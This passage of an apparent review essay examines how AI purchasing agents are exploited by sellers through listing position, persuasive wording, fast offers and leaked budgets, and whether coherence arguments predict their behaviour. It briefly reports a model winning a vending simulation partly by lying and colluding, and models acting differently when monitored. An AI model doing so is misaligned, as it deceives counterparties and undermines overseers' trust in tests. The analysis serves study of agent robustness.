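The user's loss is harder to determine, because the instructions didn't mention what the user wanted and so there was no correct choice. But the researchers assigned positions at random, so a product's position was unrelated to its quality. An agent whose choice between two lamps depends on the layout must sometimes buy the one its user would like less. In a real shop, the top row may hold the most relevant products, so favouring it may be sensible unless the shop sells those positions.

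Sellers gain much less from a place in the top row when the agent is told that the user is price sensitive. When Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2025, a place in the top row offset a price increase of about 105% with Claude Sonnet 4, by the same calculation. Telling the model to ignore position reduced this only to about 80%, but also telling it that the user was price sensitive reduced it to about 11%. For GPT-4.1, the two instructions together reduced it from about 97% to 7%.

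Sellers can also gain by rewriting their listings. Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a product's features and its competitors' sales, and asked it to write a better title without making anything up. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Only one seller rewrote its title in each test, so the gains might shrink if its rivals did the same.

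A seller can't rely on these patterns lasting. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from slightly favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one, and one fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share. They can be stable between updates, though. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved almost the same in late September as in early August.

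### Paying more for the same facts

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the value of a single sentence in a product description. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives the price increase for headphones.

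| Added sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 10.4% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the other product: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 9.3% | 0% |

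A seller could charge GPT-4o about $17 more for a $130 pair of headphones by claiming they were a best seller. Buecheler and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't by itself show irrationality, since a product's popularity may be a reason to buy it.

That defence doesn't work for the last row, where the two sentences state the same fact. GPT-4o chose the product with the more positive wording more than half the time even when it cost 18% more, or about $23 on the $130 pair. A user who cares about the product and its price gets nothing for the extra money, so this is a dominated choice. Llama 3.3 70B ignored the difference in wording, so not all language models make this mistake.

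Rivals can compete away some of this gain. If two competing products are each kept by nine in ten of their buyers, both sellers can use the positive wording, and neither can then charge extra for it. A rival can't copy a best-seller claim, though, if only one product is the best-seller.

Position mattered much less here than in Allouah and colleagues' shop. For the models that responded strongly to price, being listed first offset a price increase of at most 3.2%, but for GPT-4o mini it offset 14%. Position probably mattered less because the products were nearly identical, which made the price difference easy to notice. With eight different products, differences in brand, features and reviews make price less noticeable.

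Two of the smallest models hardly responded to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the product with the best-seller claim even when it cost more than twice as much as the other. A seller could overcharge such an agent with almost any small advantage in presentation, so the main problem is its indifference to price.

Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. With Jev, a stronger claim, of being the top seller with over 100,000 customers, was worth 15.4%, but the expert recommendation was worth only 1.5% and the positive wording was worth nothing. So a seller would have to learn which sentences work on which agent.

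### Agents and people in the same shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people directly. 17 models chose between 50 pairs of real products, where one product in a pair sometimes carried a sales message such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people made the same kinds of choice. The table shows how many percentage points more likely the models and the people were to choose a product with the given advantage.

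| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Sales message | Sales message, with ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

A strong response to ratings or prices isn't necessarily a bias, although Cherep and colleagues describe agents as strongly biased choosers. An agent that nearly always buys the higher-rated of two similar products may be serving the user well. Some of the sales messages were also useful, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and a warning that the buyer couldn't return the product.

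The models' response to sales messages is more worrying, but it was weaker in the newer GPT models when the products differed in other ways. Nine of the 17 models, including o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, responded less to the messages than people did. When ratings and prices were equal, GPT-5 still followed the message most of the time, but this did the user little harm.

Order effects also became weaker. With ratings and prices equal, GPT-4o was 39.5 points less likely to choose the product it had seen first. The effect was 13.6 points for GPT-4.1 and 5.1 points for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 effect is too small to distinguish from zero. However, the smallest version of GPT-4.1 almost always chose the first product, whatever its price or rating.

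As in the mock shop, stating the user's preferences changed the agents' behaviour. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust experts, expert recommendations had almost no effect. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, agents followed them almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. Stating preferences could therefore create a new problem, because an agent told about a tight budget may accept a much worse product to save very little.

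### Accepting the first offer and revealing the budget

A seller can also gain by replying quickly in a market where agents exchange messages. Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and buy. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, reports that these agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

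Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible when waiting has serious drawbacks. But a program that does this when it could compare several offers in seconds is usually failing to search. Accepting the first offer also weakens the protection that competition gives buyers. Suppose one restaurant immediately offers a meal for $50, and another offers the same meal for $40 a moment later. An agent that accepts the first offer pays $10 too much. If all buyers do this, restaurants have more reason to speed up their replies than to cut their prices.

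In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025), one AI agent bargained with another over the price of real consumer products. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) summarises the findings as large differences in performance between agents, along with overspending and unreasonable deals. Poor bargaining and overspending are separate kinds of loss with different causes. Suppose a phone is worth $500 to a user and the seller would accept $350. An agent that pays $480 has bargained badly, but its user still gains $20. An agent that pays $520 leaves its user $20 worse off by the user's own valuation.

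Alavi and Nozari studied how a buyer's agent can weaken its own bargaining position. They gave the agent a description of a customer who wanted headphones, such as a consultant who often took long flights. They wrote each description to suggest one of six budgets between $50 and $500 without stating it. Another model then read the agent's conversation with a seller and estimated the most the customer would pay.

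On average, the budget estimate rose by $1.00 for each extra dollar of the intended budget, with a typical error of $48. Removing personal details from the conversation hardly changed the result, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still revealed enough about the budget. When the researchers gave the agent only a number and told it to keep that number secret, the estimate rose by just 21 cents per dollar.

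A seller with such an estimate could charge each customer close to the most they would pay. The customer would still prefer the headphones at that price to no headphones, so this wouldn't be exploitation in the sense used here. It isn't a sign of incoherence either, because the agent revealed the budget by representing its user faithfully, and a perfectly coherent agent could do the same. No seller in the experiment used the estimates to set prices, so the results don't show how much customers would lose. Customers could also limit the loss by having their agents ask several sellers.

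### When the platform and the sellers both learn

Affonso modelled what happens if both a shopping platform and its sellers learn to profit from an AI buyer's weaknesses. The buyer gives each product a score:

score = α × quality − β × price + bonus

The bonus depends on the product's position, its badges, how aggressively the seller describes it, and whether the platform shows a less attractive product beside it for contrast. The higher a product's score, the more likely the agent is to buy it. The platform decides how to rank products and award badges, while six sellers decide how to describe their products and how much to pay for a better position. Each repeats whatever has earned it the most, without communicating with the others. The table gives consumers' average gain per purchase (quality minus price) after the platform and sellers have had time to learn.

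| Who learns | Consumers' gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When the platform ranks by quality, sellers' spending on their descriptions helps consumers, because the best sellers have higher profit margins and can spend more. But the platform learns that it earns more by ranking sellers according to how much they pay. The worst seller can then buy a top position and use its description to win sales. When both the platform and the sellers learn, the worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%. This requires no agreement between the platform and the sellers, which Affonso argues would make the harm difficult to address under laws against collusion.

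The agent's preference for certain positions causes most of the harm to consumers. On its own, this preference reduces their gain by 29.4%, while aggressive descriptions alone increase their gain by 10.3%. The harm disappears if the agent has no biases.

The agent in this model scores options by a fixed rule, apart from random variation. Its average scores rank the options without cycles, but its users still lose because the rule gives weight to things they don't care about. Making an agent more consistent wouldn't protect its users if it followed the wrong rule.

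Affonso's model is weak evidence about how large the losses would be in practice. Its agent is a formula instead of a language model, and Affonso set the strength of the agent's biases from earlier experiments, including Allouah and colleagues'. The model has only one platform, so consumers can't go elsewhere, and nobody corrects the agent during the 20,000 rounds. A real deployer could change shops, tell the agent to prioritise price or switch to another language model.

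### Shops that trade with real money

In March 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in an experiment with Andon Labs called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, and its tasks included avoiding bankruptcy. The Decoder reports that it lost money by selling goods below cost and giving discounts. Those losses were gains for the customers, who were Anthropic employees.

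Claudius failed by its operator's standards, but partly for lack of information. According to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), the shop had no system for checking what an item had cost, so after ordering a batch of tungsten cubes, the agent sold them for less than it had paid. Employees could have turned this into a money pump by selling the cubes back at the price the agent first paid and repeating the trade, but none of the reports describes this.

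Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run such a business. But Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* reports that Anthropic thought clearer instructions and better tools could prevent many of the mistakes. In the next phase, the company used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, gave the agent better records, and opened shops in New York and London. According to The Decoder, the business became profitable, but people could still manipulate the agent.

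Some of the improvement probably came from stricter procedures. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* reports that the agent had to check its costs before quoting a price, which led to higher prices and longer waits. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as manager, which reduced discounts by 80% and halved the number of free items. But the manager also tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers eight times as often as it refused. Because the models, tools and procedures all changed, the results don't show how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one.

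A trial at the Wall Street Journal showed how quickly the gains could disappear. In mid-November 2025, Claudius took over a snack shop in the newsroom with $1,000 to start. It was later allowed to spend up to $80 per purchase without approval. According to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a first-hand account of the trial, the agent followed its rules while only a handful of employees could message it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, it gave away almost all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5, and lost more than $1,000. Some of the journalists had deliberately deceived it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) also describes the giveaway.

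The main cause was Claudius's gullibility. An agent that believes it must give its stock away can do so without contradicting any of its preferences, just as someone who is wrong about the weather can bet coherently and lose. Making its choices more consistent wouldn't have helped Claudius unless it had also learned to doubt what customers told it.

Andon Labs has since let agents run larger businesses. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop run by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had to make a profit and spend less than $100,000, although the company's founders didn't expect it to earn much. In May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported more favourably on a Stockholm café run by another agent.

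By September, the San Francisco shop had few customers and was losing money quickly, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), citing SFGate. A shop that stocks things nobody wants loses money even if no customer exploits it. Andon Labs guarantees the employees' pay, so the company bears the loss. The agent, like a salaried trader who loses money, can stay in business as long as someone covers the losses.

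Newer models may gain more from others than they lose. Andon Labs also has models run a vending machine business for a simulated year. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 achieved the best result so far, partly by lying and colluding, according to a TechCrunch post quoted in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026). This doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 would have resisted the journalists, because an agent that deceives others may still believe what they tell it.

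## Whether the evidence on people applies to deployed AI agents

Long before companies offered shopping agents, writers on AI safety were using the money pump to predict how advanced AI systems would behave. Omohundro (2008) argued that systems able to improve themselves will represent their goals as utility functions and try to behave like rational economic agents. He called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless someone deliberately counteracts them. The text of his talk, *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. The program has to decide which game to play, and a utility function lets it weigh one against the other.

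Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes Omohundro's example of circular preferences. Someone who prefers being in San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He holds that if we can't describe an agent as maximising expected utility, it must be making dominated choices somewhere.

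Applied to agents that buy and sell, the argument needs four premises:

1. Incoherent agents accept trades that leave them worse off.
2. Someone will offer them those trades.
3. The losses will be large enough to matter.
4. The agents will then correct themselves, or someone will correct or remove them.

### Whether incoherent agents accept losing trades

Critics object that no theorem establishes the first premise in full. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the usual foundation of expected utility theory, shows that an agent's preferences fit the theory if and only if they satisfy the four axioms, but it doesn't cover losing trades. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, so an agent could meet those constraints and still have cyclic preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated plans with expected utility, but it assumes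 that preferences are complete and transitive.

Critics object most strongly to the completeness axiom. The collector who couldn't rank a painting against a violin avoided exploitation by never accepting anything worse than what he had already given up. An AI agent could follow the same rule. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming, the rule will never make it act against a preference. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't show whether such an agent can be exploited.

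An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and still pay a penny when the risk is 1%, 0.1% or smaller. It may be paying for almost nothing, but it isn't certain to lose, so this isn't a money pump.

Defenders answer that a theorem is easy to state once the assumptions are explicit. Suppose an agent has a definite price, positive or negative, for every possible swap. If no series of swaps that returns it to its starting point costs it money overall, its preferences can't form a cycle, because trading around the cycle would cost it money. Critics accept the proof but point out that it rules out only cycles, and that giving the agent a price for every swap assumes completeness. That assumption is more plausible for a purchasing agent than for AI systems in general, since a purchasing agent has to decide how much to pay for whatever it buys.

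Another objection is that coherence alone predicts nothing, because any behaviour fits some utility function if we let the function be strange enough. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* considers a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped him, but he wanted the trip. Similarly, an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might want each item at the moment of the swap.

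This objection is weaker for deployed agents, because we can judge them by what their deployers want. If a company's agent ends the day with the same stock of paper and $3 less, the company is worse off whether or not the agent valued the trading. But this standard also weakens the link between coherence and losses. An agent can have consistent preferences and still lose its deployer's money, as the buyer in Affonso's simulation did by giving weight to badges and positions.

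The evidence supports the first premise for dominated choices. Several models passed over the cheaper of two otherwise identical products, and GPT-4o paid extra for a more positive wording of the same fact. There is much less evidence for cycles. Large models seldom form them when choosing between fixed options, and none of the studies tried to run a money pump on an agent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the argument applies only to things whose own choices might thwart their preferences. Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiments give some reason to doubt that models' stated preferences are like this.

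### Whether anyone offers the trades, and what they cost

An agent gains nothing from being immune to money pumps if nobody tries to run one on it. Running one takes knowledge and preparation, and Arkes and colleagues found no report of anyone repeatedly exploiting a person's cyclic choices.

Some counterparties do try to profit from mistakes that many people share. Gyms have profited for years from customers who overestimate how often they will visit, and banks from customers who overlook a fee. Arbitrageurs on Polymarket look for inconsistent prices. But most ways of taking someone's money don't depend on incoherence. Fraudsters lie, better-informed investors wait for worse-informed ones, and landlords use their bargaining power. The journalists who emptied Claudius's shop didn't need to exploit cyclic preferences. Becoming coherent would therefore protect an agent from only a small part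 of what a determined counterparty could try.

Defenders of the money-pump argument also reply to the objection that a victim would notice the pump and stop trading. They say several traders could take turns and spread the trades over years. Doing this to a person requires a good deal of coordination for a small gain, but it is easier against an agent that keeps no record of earlier trades.

A trader could have taken about 1% of the typical inconsistent household's food spending. The large losses came from other mistakes, such as overlooked credit-card fees and Indian traders' bad bets on options.

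Organisations can also have cyclic preferences and survive. Suppose a company's three directors vote on sites for a new factory. One ranks them XYZ, another YZX and the third ZXY. The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, although every director is coherent. Many boards in competitive industries decide by majority vote, presumably because nobody offers them options in an order that would ruin the company, or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk. If a language model draws on several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, it is in much the same position as the board.

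### Whether losses lead to correction

Omohundro expected agents to correct themselves. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply this. Even if incoherence will predictably leave an agent worse off, it doesn't follow that the agent will be driven to become rational.

Correcting incoherent preferences has a drawback by the agent's own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can design its successor. To remove the cycle, it must drop one of these preferences. Suppose it drops the last and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A. The original agent prefers C to A, so it sees this as paying for something worse. It has a reason to build the successor only if it expects to lose more by keeping the cycle. Checking every choice for consistency also takes computing power that could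 be used for other things, such as better forecasts.

People correct themselves when a loss comes quickly and is easy to trace. Chu and Chu's subjects soon learned to avoid the money pump, whereas day traders in Brazil showed no sign of learning. Firms that made poor decisions were more likely to fail in crowded telephone markets, but small Texas electricity companies bid badly for years and survived.

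Some defenders now claim less than Omohundro did. They expect advanced systems to be coherent enough in practice that, for instance, people couldn't rely on a system's incoherence to shut it down. Critics can accept a version of this in which agents become more coherent in situations they meet often, especially where someone might exploit them. The evidence on people fits that version best. This evidence gives no reason to expect coherence in situations an agent rarely meets or where its losses go unnoticed.

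### How AI agents differ from people

All this evidence about exploitation and correction comes from people and firms. AI agents differ from them in ways that could make exploitation more or less likely.

| Difference from people | Effect on exploitation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model share its errors | More | Theory, and tests in which a model repeats the same bias |
| Sellers can probe a model cheaply | More | Researchers' own experiments |
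| An agent need not forget a subscription | Less | Forecasts, with no direct measurement |
| The deployer can replace or retrain the agent | Less, if the deployer notices the loss | Fewer price mistakes in newer models |
| The counterparty may also be an AI agent | Either | Simulations and bargaining experiments |
| Consumer law may not cover the purchase | More | Unsettled law |

### An error worth finding

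Suppose a bias makes a buyer overpay by 0.50 per purchase, and discovering the bias costs a seller 10,000. The seller must make 20,000 sales to recover the cost. A person who bought the product 100 times a year would take 200 years to make that many purchases, so the bias isn't worth finding. If one model makes a million purchases a year for its users, the seller recovers the cost in about a week and gains 490,000 by the end of the first year.

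Sellers already profit from people's errors when many people share them. If a fifth of human customers had this bias, a million purchases would still yield 100,000, and the seller wouldn't need to know which customers they were. Copying matters most for errors that few people share. One shopper's cycle among three brands of coffee is worthless to a seller, because the next shopper has a different cycle or none. If a popular model has the cycle, it affects everyone who shops through that model. This is the best reason to think money pumps might be worth running on AI agents, even though hardly anyone seems to run them on people.

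Competition would reduce each seller's profit. If 50 sellers each spent 10,000 to find the same bias and then split the 500,000 equally, they would only break even. If they also competed on price, some of the money could go back to buyers, as in the models of safety in markets.

Shared errors can also distort prices for everyone. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that agents' mistakes don't distort prices if the mistakes average out to zero, they are independent, and no single buyer has much influence on the market. Copies of one model don't make independent mistakes. If they all overvalue products in the top row, demand for those products rises, and prices no longer reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.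 However, they also cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' mistaken choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

Copies of a model share an error only if they behave alike, and a deployer's instructions can change how they behave. When Allouah and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to ignore the position of products in their shop, and told it that the user was price sensitive, a place in the top row lost most of its value. A seller who had measured the bias without those instructions would have greatly overestimated what a top-row place was worth.

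### Cheap and repeated tests

A seller can ask a model thousands of questions before making any offer to a real customer, and start a new session each time. A dean who wants to learn a professor's preferences has to make him offers, which the professor may remember. Ford and colleagues called each model 4,500 times to find the contradictions between its prices and its exchanges. At one cent per call, that would cost $45, far below the 10,000 in the example. Sellers can also read the published results for free.

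Online shops can run tests on people too, but they need real visitors, risk losing sales, and learn mainly about the average visitor. Chen and colleagues found that a shopper's consistency in one pair of years hardly predicted her consistency in another, so detailed knowledge of one shopper goes out of date quickly.

A seller's knowledge of a model can also go out of date. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference between the top and bottom rows. If the developer in the earlier example replaced the model after 10,000 purchases, the seller would have earned 5,000 from a bias that cost 10,000 to find. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, warns that AI agents' behaviour shifts with prompts, retraining and setting, so economists' models of that behaviour may fail when conditions change. Sellers face the same difficulty, although they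 can repeat their tests after every update.

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe a young industry that already rewrites online content to influence language models. They expect platforms to design their pages for the same purpose.

### Remembering to cancel

AI agents could prevent forgetfulness more easily than any other mistake. An agent that reviewed every subscription monthly could prevent most of the losses that Einav and colleagues attribute to inattention.

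Shahidi and colleagues think agents may be most likely to reduce firms' excess profits in markets where firms exploit consumers' biases. One of their examples is a customer who chooses the wrong phone plan for her usage. An agent could use two years of her bills to work out what each plan would cost her. This is a forecast, and they recall that many economists wrongly expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers. Those differences persisted partly because sellers found new ways to make their prices hard to compare.

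An agent can remember a subscription only if it is built to keep records between tasks. Without them, it can't cancel a free trial it accepted in March. It also has to know whether the user still wants the service. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people often can't state their preferences fully and that agents can misread the preferences they do state. A user who hasn't opened her newspaper app since May might want to cancel, or she might be on holiday.

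Agents can also be inattentive in ways that people usually aren't. When one of eight otherwise identical products was 10% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it about a third of the time. Few people would miss that discount if all eight prices were in front of them. So we can't predict an agent's mistakes just by removing forgetfulness from the list of human ones.

### Who bears the loss and who can fix it

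AI agents' mistakes can shrink faster than people's usually do. A deployer can switch to another model in an afternoon, and the developer can train a better one, whereas a gym member who keeps overestimating her willpower can't replace her own judgment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed a 1% discount in about a fifth of trials, and its successor almost never did.

A deployer has to notice a loss before acting on it. Suppose an agent overpays by an average of $0.50 per purchase, and the prices of comparable purchases vary with a standard deviation of $10. To tell the bias from chance with reasonable confidence, the deployer needs about (2 × 10/0.50)² = 1,600 purchases. A household that buys 200 things a year would need eight years of records, while a large company might make that many purchases in a morning. Households may therefore depend on companies, researchers or the model's developer to find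 the errors.

The party that can fix the agent may also profit from its mistakes. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between an agent that the customer brings to a shopping platform and one that the platform supplies. The platform's agent may work better because it has access to more data and tools, but it may also steer customers towards whatever earns the platform the most. If the agent overpays by 0.50 and the platform receives part of that money, the platform has little reason to correct it. An agent that is free to use and funded by advertising would create a similar conflict of interest.

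### When the seller is an AI agent too

An AI agent selling to a person may have an advantage that a human seller lacks. Brunnermeier calls it asymmetric understanding, meaning that one party can reliably predict how the other will respond but the other can't do the same. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, while people often can't tell why an AI system acted as it did. Existing economic models show how someone can exploit a person who misunderstands cause and effect.

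That advantage may disappear when the buyer also uses an agent. Two AI traders might both be unable to work out the other's preferences, so neither could plan a sequence of trades around them. Or the seller's agent might run on the same model as the buyer's and could then predict the buyer's response by considering the same offer itself.

A buyer's agent can be more patient than its user. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027, because negotiating for longer takes only computing power. Hadfield and Koh add that deployers could choose how eager their agents are to reach a deal. A less eager agent usually gets a better price, but if both sides use one, they may fail to reach a deal even though neither agent is incoherent. For example, if a phone is worth $500 to the buyer and $350 to the seller, any price in between benefits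 both. But if the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than $400 and the seller's refuses to accept less than $450, the buyer and seller miss out on a combined gain of $150.

Competition protects buyers because sellers undercut each other, and AI sellers could also weaken that protection. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, both in experiments and in real markets. If sellers' agents learn to do this, an incoherent buyer is closer to the position of the monopolist's customer in Laibson's example, who ended up with less to consume on every day.

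### What the law covers

Some legal protections help human buyers even when they are careless. A cap on late fees helps a cardholder whether she or her agent chose the card. But rules against misleading consumers are harder to apply if the consumer never saw the listing. Suppose a seller adds a sentence to a listing that no person would notice but makes one popular model pay 10% more. It isn't obvious whether the seller has misled the customer, or whether the customer can return the product because her agent chose badly.

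Hadfield and Koh don't settle whether consumer law covers such purchases, and neither do Shahidi and colleagues, who describe responsibility for agents' actions as contested. It could fall on the person who delegated the decision or on the firm that built or deployed the agent. In 2024 the European Union extended its product liability rules to software and its updates, but those rules cover defective products and don't by themselves determine what happens after a bad bargain.

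Hadfield and Koh explain why the ordinary law of agency may not help. It usually holds someone responsible for what their agent does within the authority they gave, or appeared to give. That works for an instruction to buy a particular printer, but it is much less clear what authority someone has given by telling an agent to make $1 million. AI agents also lack the registration and identity systems that let courts find the people and companies behind a transaction and hold them to account.

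Disclosure rules might work better for agents than they have for people. US law required credit-card statements to include repayment information, but this barely changed how much cardholders paid. An agent could read every statement and act on it, though no study here has tested whether agents would.

### What deployers and training select for

In the selection theorems, a trader with bad forecasts loses influence because its wealth shrinks. An AI agent usually has no wealth of its own. It spends its deployer's money, and the deployer can refill the account, just as wages refill a losing trader's. Agents therefore disappear when deployers stop using them or developers replace them, not because small losses compound.

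This would change if the law treated AI agents as persons, an option Hadfield and Koh discuss. Agents would then need assets of their own for courts to seize. An agent that made enough bad trades could go bankrupt, so selection would work more as it does in the theorems. It would still favour accuracy and saving at least as much as coherence.

Until then, the outcome depends on what deployers can see and what they care about. They can see prices, refunds and complaints, but not whether an agent's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Shahidi and colleagues also expect people to use agents that decide no better than they would themselves, or even worse, if the agents save enough effort. Suppose one agent is free but overpays by $2 per purchase, while another never overpays but charges $3 per purchase. A sensible deployer picks the first because it costs less overall, so the agent that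 makes more mistakes gets the business.

A deployer can also stop a money pump without changing the agent's cyclic preferences. A few lines of software could block any trade that would return the account to goods it held earlier with less money than it had then. Anthropic did something similar when it made its shopkeeping agent check costs before quoting a price. People use such rules too, and Loomes and colleagues noted that some ignore unsolicited offers.

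Training has a similar limitation, because it improves whatever developers measure. Claude Sonnet 4 was better than its predecessor at spotting a lower price but worse at spotting a better rating. Even a good measure may not be enough. In an example from Brunnermeier, developers use data from decades of falling interest rates to train a trading system to earn high returns for the risk it takes. The system may learn to always favour long-term bonds, because they served that goal throughout its training. Its results will look excellent until rates rise. Its preferences may be consistent throughout, in which case a test of coherence wouldn't reveal the mistake. Brunnermeier also cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they had signs that someone was monitoring them, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

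Developers may still produce coherent agents without aiming for coherence. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, larger models formed fewer preference cycles, with no sign that this was because they had been exploited. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, so a developer who selects for accuracy may get some consistency as a by-product. Capable agents could therefore turn out to be coherent, as predicted, even if exploitation has little to do with it. But in Ajayi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 was less consistent than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini.

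Exploitation might even push deployers to spread across different models instead of choosing more coherent ones. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value depends on which agents other people use, since one type may do well by exploiting another. In the earlier example, a bias was worth finding only in a model that made at least 20,000 purchases before its next update. A deployer could escape the loss by moving to an equally incoherent model that makes only 15,000 purchases, because no seller would spend 10,000 to gain 7,500.
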